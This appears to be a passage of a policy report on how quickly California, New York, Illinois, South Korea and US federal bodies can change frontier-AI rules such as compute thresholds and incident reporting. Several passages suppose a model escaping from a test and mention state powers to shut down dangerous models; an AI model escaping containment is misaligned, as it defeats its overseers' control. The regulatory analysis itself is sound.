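| New definitions take effect | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Months since input closed | 19 | 11 |

The largest training runs would grow about 13-fold in 19 months at the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI reports. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^26 will nearly double in 2027 alone, so the Department would have to allow for growth in its recommendation. If the Legislature passed nothing in 2027, the next ordinary effective date would be 1 January 2029, 31 months after the input closed.

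An urgency statute is easier to justify for tightening the rules than for loosening them. After a serious cyberattack, legislators could easily explain why public safety required a lower threshold immediately, but they would find it much harder to argue that reducing paperwork for a few developers was an emergency. Because an urgency statute needs a two-thirds vote, however, opponents of tightening could block it if just 14 senators withheld their votes.

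Legislators sometimes avoid both delays by putting a change in a bill attached to the state budget. Such a bill needs only a simple majority and takes effect immediately. If they did this with the 2027 budget, new definitions could apply by July, 13 months after the input period closed. The bill would have to contain budget-related spending, which legislators can usually arrange. Critics would object to settling a disputed safety question this way.

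The Legislature can update the definitions without waiting for the Department. In November 2026, Newsom published a separate set of recommendations, which *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes as proposals for legislation. They would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training and release. They would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). A bill to carry out these proposals could also include new definitions, whatever the Department recommended.

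Newsom leaves office in early January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any such bill. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that the audit provisions dropped from his legislation could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom has now revived the idea of independent checks in his own proposals. The Attorney General's power might return too. Newsom also proposes that the state set baseline safety standards. If the Legislature let an agency write and update them, that agency could have more power than the Attorney General would have had in 2025.

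### The rulemaking powers that remain

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's. The federal rules must be meant to deal with catastrophic risk and be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. To use them, a developer must tell the Office. The developer then meets California's reporting duty by following the federal rules, and breaks California law if it doesn't follow them.

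The Office can't use this power to lower the compute threshold or make a developer follow a stricter federal rule that the developer hasn't chosen. Using the power could also reduce what California learns, because the Office can approve a federal rule that doesn't require developers to report to the state. If the federal government later weakened that rule, the Office would have to withdraw its approval, and developers following the rule would go back to reporting to California.

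The power extends to federal guidance documents, which may be voluntary. If the Office approved one and a developer chose to follow it, state law would make it enforceable against that developer. The committee's September analysis suggests the power could help create a national standard for incident reports. There is no public sign that the Office has used the power. Mondaq reported in July 2026 that federal AI legislation was unlikely in the near term.

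Developers can change some of their own duties faster than any official can. A large frontier developer must follow its published safety framework, but it can rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It can also replace the quarterly schedule for its confidential summaries of internal risks with another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and reports to the Office. A company could use either option to tighten or loosen its commitments. The Attorney General could sue if the new framework left out something that SB 53 requires, but not merely because it was less strict than the old one.

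Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up both. Neither CBS News nor Random Lengths News mentions any power to change SB 53's definitions or reporting duties. The standards could still affect disclosure indirectly, because large frontier developers already have to say how far they used outside evaluators, and the state may soon have more influence over which evaluators count as credible.

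California's general privacy law covers businesses with revenue above a set amount, which the California Privacy Protection Agency adjusts for inflation every two years. In January 2025, the agency raised it from $25 million to $26.625 million. SB 53 has no similar adjustment, so inflation will slowly lower its $500 million revenue threshold in real terms unless the Legislature raises it. Adding an inflation adjustment would be easy, but it wouldn't update the compute threshold.

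## Rules written by agencies or cabinets in New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York has given a state office some of the rulemaking power that California's legislators removed from SB 53. The office can change what developers report, but not which developers the law covers. South Korea's government can change the compute threshold by decree. Illinois seems to delegate less than New York or South Korea, and relies on outside auditors to check what companies disclose.

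### What New York's office can change

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows SB 53. The amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026) has the same thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and nothing in it lets an official change them. The company from the first section, whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations, is therefore outside the law in New York too.

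The Act assigns its implementation to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". DIGIT also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that this would serve safety and transparency. The section's examples include information about what happened after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending safety frameworks to the office, but DIGIT isn't limited to these.

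Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this rulemaking authority "broad". But a developer could argue that the word "consider" only lets DIGIT study new requirements and recommend them in the yearly report it owes the Legislature from 2028. The better reading is that DIGIT can impose them, because the sentence comes under the heading "Rulemaking authority" and an office doesn't need a statute's permission to consider new requirements.

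New York's definition of a critical safety incident has the same gap as California's, so a developer might not have to report a model that escaped from a test without hurting anyone. DIGIT could try to require reports of escapes separately, without changing the definition. Developers would reply that the Legislature deliberately limited the duty to cases with injuries. In *Boreali v. Axelrod*, a 1987 case, New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the Legislature. DIGIT has a better case than the council did, since its statute specifically mentions additional reporting, while the council relied on a general power over public health. A rule requiring follow-up reports about incidents that already qualify would be the easiest to defend.

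DIGIT can also require more information through the disclosure statement that a large frontier developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The Act requires the statement to include owners and contact details, along with "all the information required by the office". For example, DIGIT could add the training compute of each frontier model, and fine a company $1,000 for each day it failed to file. It probably couldn't ask about smaller models, because the Act applies only to frontier models.

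DIGIT could come closest to moving the threshold by writing a rule on how to count compute. The statute counts the same work as SB 53 and doesn't mention synthetic training data. If the company spent 2 × 10^25 operations generating data for its 9 × 10^25 model, a rule that counted this work would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make the company a large frontier developer. The company would probably sue, arguing that generating data comes before training. Even if DIGIT won, the rule would only affect models already close to the threshold.

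Some of the powers that DIGIT shares with California's Office of Emergency Services are a little stronger in New York. DIGIT can let developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reports, but those developers must send New York a copy of each report. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to replace the quarterly schedule for its summaries of internal risks, whereas in California it only has to tell the state. The Department has already used guidance to set the deadline for these summaries at 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

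DIGIT may also pass confidential reports to other governments. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests doing this through a platform that state financial regulators already use. Officials elsewhere could then see reports that their own laws don't require, and no legislature would have to vote.

### How long a New York rule takes

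There is no public sign that DIGIT has proposed a rule. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, and has since opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January. The Act's timing may also have discouraged an early proposal, because the section granting the rulemaking power takes effect only on 1 January 2027 and the Act lacks the clause, common in New York laws, that lets an agency adopt rules before then. DIGIT can still prepare a draft in the meantime.

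An ordinary rule goes through four steps:

1. The Department posts a draft on its website for informal comment. It allowed ten days for its draft rules on "buy now, pay later" loans, according to PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations*.
2. It publishes a formal proposal in the State Register and accepts comments for 60 days.
3. If it then makes substantial changes, it publishes the revised text and accepts comments for another 45 days.
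4. It adopts the rule, which normally takes effect when the State Register announces the adoption.

If DIGIT began drafting on 1 December 2026, it could have a simple new reporting duty in force by early May 2027, provided it made no substantial changes after the comments. The loan rules have moved much more slowly. According to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute*, the Legislature passed the underlying law in May 2025 and the Department formally proposed the rules on 15 July 2026, so 14 months passed before the 60-day comment period began. Those rules set up a whole licensing system, so one new report should take less time, but DIGIT is a new office with few staff.

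In an emergency, DIGIT could put a rule into effect on the day it files it with the Secretary of State. It would have to find that immediate adoption was necessary for public health, safety or general welfare, and that waiting for comments would be contrary to the public interest. An emergency rule lasts up to 90 days, and the agency can renew it for up to 60 days at a time while it works on a permanent one. After a serious cyberattack in January 2027, for example, DIGIT could immediately require follow-up reports from covered developers. It could not use an emergency rule to cover the company with the 9 × 10^25 model, because the emergency procedure speeds up rulemaking but does not expand DIGIT's authority under the statute.

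New York's Legislature can be quick by comparison. Legislators introduced the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act in early January 2026 and passed it on 11 March, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But she had agreed the changes with legislative leaders before she signed the original Act in December 2025, so most bills will take longer.

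Legislators are considering a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years and require yearly outside audits and quarterly reports on research done by AI, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The company with $2 billion in revenue might well meet the spending test. DIGIT could perhaps require some of the extra reports by rule, but it could not cover that company without the bill.

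### What Illinois delegates

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. Its main addition to the Californian model is a yearly independent audit of whether each large frontier developer complies with the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

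The Act itself sets detailed requirements on auditor competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the results. The auditor must also have access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). Only the legislature can rewrite these requirements. It's less clear whether the state agency that administers the Act could add to them by rule, for instance by requiring auditors to test models themselves instead of reviewing the developer's own tests.

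If the Illinois agency does have that authority, it would still have to accept comments on a proposed rule for at least 45 days and then send it to a joint committee of 12 legislators, who have up to 45 more days to examine it. Eight of them can block it. An emergency rule can take effect on filing and last up to 150 days.

The agency's clearer powers are modest. It can charge large developers fees to cover its costs, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. It also recommends changes to the Act in a regular report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a further duty. After consulting the Attorney General, the agency must list on its website any federal rules that are equivalent to the state's or stricter. Compliance with a listed rule can then count as compliance with the Illinois requirement.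 The list covers audits and risk mitigation as well as incident reports, so it goes further than the corresponding powers in California and New York. Listing a rule mostly loosens the requirements, because it gives developers another way to comply. The agency could update the web page in a day.

Audits could become stricter without a rule or a bill if auditors came to expect better evidence. But much of what they check depends on the safety framework that each developer writes for itself. An auditor could verify that a company tested every new model for hacking ability, for example, only while the company promised to do so. Government could instead license auditors and set conditions for keeping the licence. DLA Piper reports that a federal discussion draft would do this, and that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. The Illinois legislature could still change the standards in 2027,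 before the first audits begin.

### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies with the most powerful AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks, and to report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act leaves the compute threshold for these duties to a presidential decree. President Lee Jae-myung signed the first such decree, No. 36053, on 21 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*.

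The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, partly to match the American figure. Compute isn't the only condition. The draft summarised by Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* also required a system to meet criteria that the ministry publishes in a notice. The US International Trade Administration describes these criteria as the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that such notices rank below the decree and above non-binding guidelines, and specify what companies must document and when they must file it.

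A system is covered only if it meets every condition, so the ministry can loosen the rules by making its own criteria harder to satisfy. Relaxing those criteria would cover more systems, but only a change to the decree could cover systems below the 10^26 threshold.

In September 2025 the ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad met the compute standard, according to the Asia Business Daily. But Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok-3, which was released seven months earlier, is more than four times the threshold. The ministry may have been waiting for companies to confirm their figures. As long as officials believe that no model has reached the threshold, they get no reports and learn little about where it should be set.

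To amend the decree, the ministry drafts the change, consults other ministries and normally gives the public 40 days to comment. The government's legislation ministry checks the text, the cabinet approves it and the president signs it. A change that makes regulation stricter must also go before a regulatory review committee. A decree that imposes duties then normally cannot take effect for at least 30 days, unless there is a special reason for urgency.

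The government moved the original decree through most of this process in 70 days. The public notice ran from 12 November to 22 December 2025, the president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, and it took effect the next day. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry kept the draft largely unchanged and rejected calls to suspend the duties. The ministry agreed to suspend fines temporarily and has said this grace period will last at least a year.

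The government has already amended the decree once. The ministry published the draft on 21 May 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The government approved it 54 days later, on 14 July, and it took effect on 21 July. The amendment dealt with public procurement, support for start-ups and help for people who have difficulty using AI, a group that now includes farmers and jobseekers. There is no sign that it changed the compute threshold. In both cases the Act set a deadline for the government, but a change to the threshold would have no such deadline.

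### Which of them could halve the threshold

The table is based on an assumed start date of 1 December 2026 for work on a lower threshold. For New York and Illinois, it shows the earliest realistic date for lowering the threshold by bill, since their agencies can't lower it themselves.

| Body | Could it halve the threshold alone? | Earliest realistic date for a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New York's DIGIT | No | Late March 2027, if the Legislature repeats its 2026 pace |
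| Illinois's administering agency | No | July 2027, if the legislature passes a bill by the end of May |
| South Korea's president and cabinet | Yes | Mid-April 2027 |

The South Korean date allows one month for drafting, 70 days from public notice to signature, and 30 days before the decree takes effect. New York could in theory be slightly faster, but only if the governor and both houses agreed at the start of the session. South Korea's date is more dependable because its government doesn't need a vote in the National Assembly, though the government could double the threshold just as easily.

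The model with 9 × 10^25 operations would exceed a threshold of 5 × 10^25. In South Korea, though, it would also have to meet the other conditions to be covered, and a dangerous model with narrow abilities might not.

Halving the threshold also offsets less than a year of progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, halving the threshold offsets about seven and a half months. If it falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's author guesses, halving offsets only 3.6 months, and South Korea would need more than four months to make the change.

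### How a federal override would affect the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. This is called preemption, and Congress hasn't done it for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

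The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws without a new statute. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws already conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to preempt state law.

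That objection seems right about the order itself, since a president can't repeal a state statute, but lawsuits can still have an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. The task force could also sue over a new DIGIT rule, and an office with few staff might prefer to avoid the case.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, is the most important bill for these powers. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If "new" means adopted after the bill becomes law, existing duties would survive but states could no longer tighten them. DIGIT could keep collecting the reports that the RAISE Act already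 requires, but could not add one about escaped models. It might still be able to change a filing date, since that is arguably not a substantive obligation, and the quoted clause would not stop it from loosening its rules. In Illinois, there would be a dispute over whether the audit requirement is "new", because the state enacted it in 2026 but the audits don't begin until 2028.

The length of such a ban would matter a great deal. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft set it at three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, they would be 125 times larger after three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who has proposed his own AI safety bill, told Keith's panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers of the lobby group CCIA argued on the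 same panel for one national standard, because companies that operate in every state would otherwise face conflicting rules and definitions.

Trahan is rewriting the bill. On 19 November she published a summary of a version that would set a federal minimum and leave in place state laws that give more protection. She may advance it without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under this version DIGIT could keep adding reporting duties above the minimum. But it could be hard to decide which law gives more protection if, for example, a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but covered fewer developers. Trahan hasn't released the full text, so it isn't clear whether a court or an agency would compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

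Anthropic has privately shared a competing draft bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The November elections improved the prospects for Trahan's approach. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats from January. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal minimum would therefore need some Republican support and probably President Trump's signature. Until Congress passes a law, DIGIT keeps the power it gains on 1 January.

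## Requiring reports under the US Defense Production Act

The US Department of Commerce has already made AI developers report to it without a federal AI law. In January 2024 it sent them a mandatory survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the survey a year later, but section 705 is still law and expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

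### What section 705 allows

Congress passed the act with seven titles in the first months of the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress kept only three titles when it first renewed the act in 1953, and let the powers to requisition property and to control wages and prices lapse. Section 705, in the surviving Title VII, lets the president require reports and records from "any person", inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony.

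The section lets the president require information that he or she judges necessary or appropriate for carrying out the act. It expressly covers studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and check that no government agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

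Section 705 has no compute threshold, so Commerce could survey the company from the first section, whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and ask what the company knows about the model's hacking ability. California's officials can ask the same question, but the company can refuse to answer them.

The act's better-known powers are in the other two titles. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other work. Title III lets him finance extra production through loans, purchases and subsidies. In October 2026 Trump used this power for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

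In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to invoke the act to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's limits on military use. That would have required more than the survey power in section 705, which doesn't let officials compel a company to provide a product. They can use section 705 to find out what a developer's tests showed, but not to order the developer to run more tests, change the model or delay the release.

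### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from two groups. The first was companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security or public health. A model could meet this definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. The second was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including cloud companies that trained no models.

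The order required the Secretary to define the technical conditions for both groups and update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Interim thresholds applied until she did so. Her power to amend was broad, because she could raise or lower the thresholds or base them on something other than compute, and no legislature or committee could block her choice. In September 2024 the Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used this power to propose changes.

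| Condition | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, most models | More than 10^26 operations for the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run | Possibly loosens |
| Training compute, models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same number, in a separate survey | None |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | Same number, "without sparsity" | Loosens or clarifies |
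| Cluster's networking speed | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second | Loosens |
| Cluster's location | In a single data centre | No condition | Tightens |

The biological threshold is a thousandth of the general one because even a model that is small compared with language models can help someone design a pathogen.

Sparsity lets chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise a speed that assumes it, which is twice the ordinary speed. A cluster needs about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach the threshold at the ordinary speed of 989 trillion operations per second used in the European Commission's example, but only about 50,500 at the advertised speed. The order didn't say which speed to use, so the proposal specified one.

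The higher networking threshold would probably have excluded older clusters and general-purpose data centres, since operators often connect chips for large training runs at 400 gigabits per second. Dropping the location condition would have brought in clusters spread over several sites if the links between them were fast enough. The proposal doesn't explain either change.

The rule's training-run wording could have created a loophole. If a developer spent 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's main training and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the order's threshold, but the developer could argue that neither run exceeded the rule's threshold. The Bureau could reply that its definition of training includes fine-tuning, so the two stages count as one run. A clearer definition in the final rule would have prevented this dispute.

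The proposal did settle how to count operations when a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, as chips often do. The Bureau would have counted this as two operations. Counting it as one would have roughly halved every developer's total.

### From the survey to the proposed rule

| Date | Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 0 |
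| 26 January 2024 | The Bureau sends its survey | 88 |
| 28 January 2024 | The 90-day deadline | 90 |
| 11 September 2024 | The Bureau publishes its proposed rule | 317 |
| 11 October 2024 | Comments close | 347 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | 448 |

The Bureau sent the survey two days before the deadline to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use models. The Bureau wrote in the Federal Register that the survey collected information on the subjects listed in section 4.2(a) of the order, including training plans and red-teaming results.

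The public can't judge how useful the answers were. Section 705 bars the government from publishing confidential responses unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence, and the Bureau didn't say how many companies it surveyed.

The Bureau could move quickly partly because it already ran surveys of this kind. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions, and approval usually takes months. The Bureau already had general approval to survey defence-related industries, and it planned to rely on that approval for the standing rule.

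Under that rule, companies would have had to email notices by the 15th of January, April, July and October, covering runs and clusters planned for the next six months. A company would have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's follow-up questions, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer, though it could have asked for more time. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop filing.

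This schedule would have given early warning of runs planned well ahead, but not of sudden decisions. If a company decided on 16 April to start training immediately, its next notice would be due on 15 July. Even if the Bureau sent questions the same day, the answers might not arrive until 14 August. Many training runs would have finished by then, since a cluster at the threshold, running at half its peak speed, could complete 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The duty to report the cluster itself would partly fill this gap, because companies plan data centres further ahead than individual runs.

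The rule would have covered more than the European and Californian regimes in two respects. Training alone would have triggered it, so it would have applied even to models that a company never meant to release, and companies would have had to report their plans before training began. But it covered only US citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and individuals located in the United States, so a Chinese company working in China would have had no duty to report. The company in the running example would not have had to report either. Its 20,000 chips have a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the cluster threshold, and its model is 10% below the model threshold.

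The proposal would have made thresholds harder to update than questions. The threshold figures were in the text of the regulation, so the Bureau would have needed another rule to change them. The questions had to address four subjects but, in the proposal's words, "may not be limited to" those. The Bureau could have used its next email to add a question about models that escape from tests, for example.

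### How a federal rule takes effect

Most federal rules go through these steps:

1. The agency drafts a proposal. If the rule is significant, as the Bureau's was, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft, normally for up to 90 days.
2. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register and usually accepts comments for 30 to 60 days.
3. It considers the comments, revises the text and sends a significant rule back to the White House for another review.
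4. It publishes the final rule with its reasons. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 if it has major economic effects.

The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the ordinary rulemaking statute and requires only publication and at least 30 days for comments, the period the Bureau allowed. In urgent and compelling circumstances, officials can issue a temporary rule first and take comments afterwards. Commerce could therefore require reports almost at once after a serious cyberattack, as it sometimes issues export-control rules with immediate effect.

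The Bureau didn't issue a final rule in the 101 days between the end of the comment period and Trump's inauguration. A few days after revoking the order, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his new AI policy.

A final rule would have been harder to undo than the order, because an agency normally has to go through rulemaking again to repeal one. However, under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority in each house of the new Congress and the president's signature could cancel any rule finished after about mid-August 2024. The Bureau published its proposal after that date, so a final rule would have been open to cancellation. Cancellation would also have barred the Bureau from issuing a substantially similar rule without a new law. Leaving the rule unfinished avoided that bar and kept the option open for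 a later administration.

### Whether section 705 covers commercial AI

No court ruled on the reporting programme before Trump ended it. The main dispute is whether a power to study the defence industry covers safety tests on models that companies sell mostly to civilians.

The act defines national defence as programmes for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and several related activities, as well as the protection of critical infrastructure. It does not name AI. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. The same concern applies to surveys, because almost every industry sells something to the armed forces. If such sales were enough to bring an industry under the definition,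 the government could demand reports from nearly any company.

Critics can also argue that an industry study should find out what companies can supply. Test results showing whether a model could help a terrorist build a biological weapon concern a danger to the public, not the country's capacity to produce military equipment. A duty to report every quarter, with no end date, also looks more like regulating an industry than studying it.

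The government's best answer is that it can't know what an industry can supply without knowing whether the product works, and that red-teaming results are evidence of whether AI models work. The Bureau points out in its proposal that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and that more capable models could make this equipment more effective. The government therefore needs to know which companies can build such models. It also needs to know whether the models behave reliably, since an error in a weapon can kill people, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them.

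The Bureau also wanted to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might misuse American models. This reason is weaker by itself, because it concerns what others might do with a product rather than what American companies can supply. The Bureau linked it to the act by saying the results would show whether the government needed to invest in countermeasures. For a model that is good at breaking into computers, officials could also rely on the act's words about critical infrastructure, so a survey of the company in the running example would be fairly easy to defend.

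The wording of section 705 helps answer the objection to quarterly reports, because it lets the president "require such reports" by regulation, which would be an odd way to request information only once. Still, the reports have to help carry out the act, so a rule requiring reports on bias in hiring or harm to children would be much harder to defend than one on model security.

### The major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright*

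Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old clean-air law to shift the country's electricity away from coal. Opponents of AI reporting could draw a close comparison, because Congress wrote section 705 decades before large AI models existed, AI is now among the country's most valuable industries, and Congress has debated AI safety bills without passing a comprehensive one. When the survey went out, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was also looking at legislation. Opponents could cite this as a sign that the administration doubted its existing powers.

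The comparison is weaker for what the rule would have required of companies. The Bureau estimated that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reports. If 15 companies reported, the most the Bureau thought were above the thresholds, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's work. In 2023, by contrast, the Court used the doctrine to block a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt. The importance of AI doesn't make every question about it a major one, and answering a confidential questionnaire doesn't change how a company builds or sells its models.

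The argument would become stronger if the government used the answers to control releases, or if the rule covered more companies. In September 2024 the Bureau said that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed it by the end of 2026. Having more models above the threshold would make the rule more useful but also easier to describe as regulation of an industry.

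The government might reply that the major questions doctrine shouldn't apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made this argument in a 2025 opinion, but the Court hasn't adopted it. In February 2026 the Court held, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that a 1977 emergency-powers law doesn't let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though the president had declared national emergencies. The other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. Citing national defence may therefore not protect a new use of an old law, but section 705 at least mentions reports, whereas the 1977 law doesn't mention tariffs.

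The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024, between the survey and the proposed rule. The decision ended forty years in which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now have to decide for themselves what "national defense" and "industrial base" mean, and the Bureau's view carries weight only if it persuades them.

But the Court also said that Congress can give an agency discretion, and that a word such as "appropriate" may do this. A judge then has to determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. Section 705 contains the word "appropriate" and expressly refers to the president's discretion. Once a judge accepted that frontier models belong to the industrial base, the Bureau would therefore have considerable freedom to decide which companies to ask, how often and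 about what. It would still have to justify its thresholds. It had not explained its change from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and would have had to do so in the final rule.

The government would probably win a case about a single survey on the security and reliability of frontier models, because it closely resembles the industry studies that section 705 mentions. A permanent duty to report quarterly has a reasonable basis in the text but is less certain to survive in court, especially if the questions went beyond what a defence buyer would need to know. Congress could remove most of the doubt with one sentence stating that section 705 covers frontier models.

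### Where the power stands in December 2026

Most of the act expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that are exempt, and section 705 isn't one of them.

The act's main powers expired on 30 September 2025. During the lapse, agencies couldn't award new contracts with priority over a company's other work, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress revived the act in November, but only until 30 January 2026. In December it extended the act to 30 September 2026 through the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

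Trump signed the latest extension in early September 2026 as part of a stopgap funding law. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the powers the law extended. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the relevant part, gives the new expiry date as 11 December. Section 705 is therefore still in force in early December, with only days left.

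Short extensions would cause trouble for a standing reporting rule. If the Bureau's rule had been in force in 2025, the notice due on 15 October would have fallen during the lapse. Section 705 offers a partial safeguard because it lets the president use its powers while the act is in effect and for two years afterwards. A company could argue that this extra period ended when section 705 itself expired, but that reading would give the two-year provision almost no effect. A stronger objection is that little of the act remains to be carried out once its other powers have lapsed. Officials could probably still collect information about past contracts, but a new AI survey would be harder to justify.

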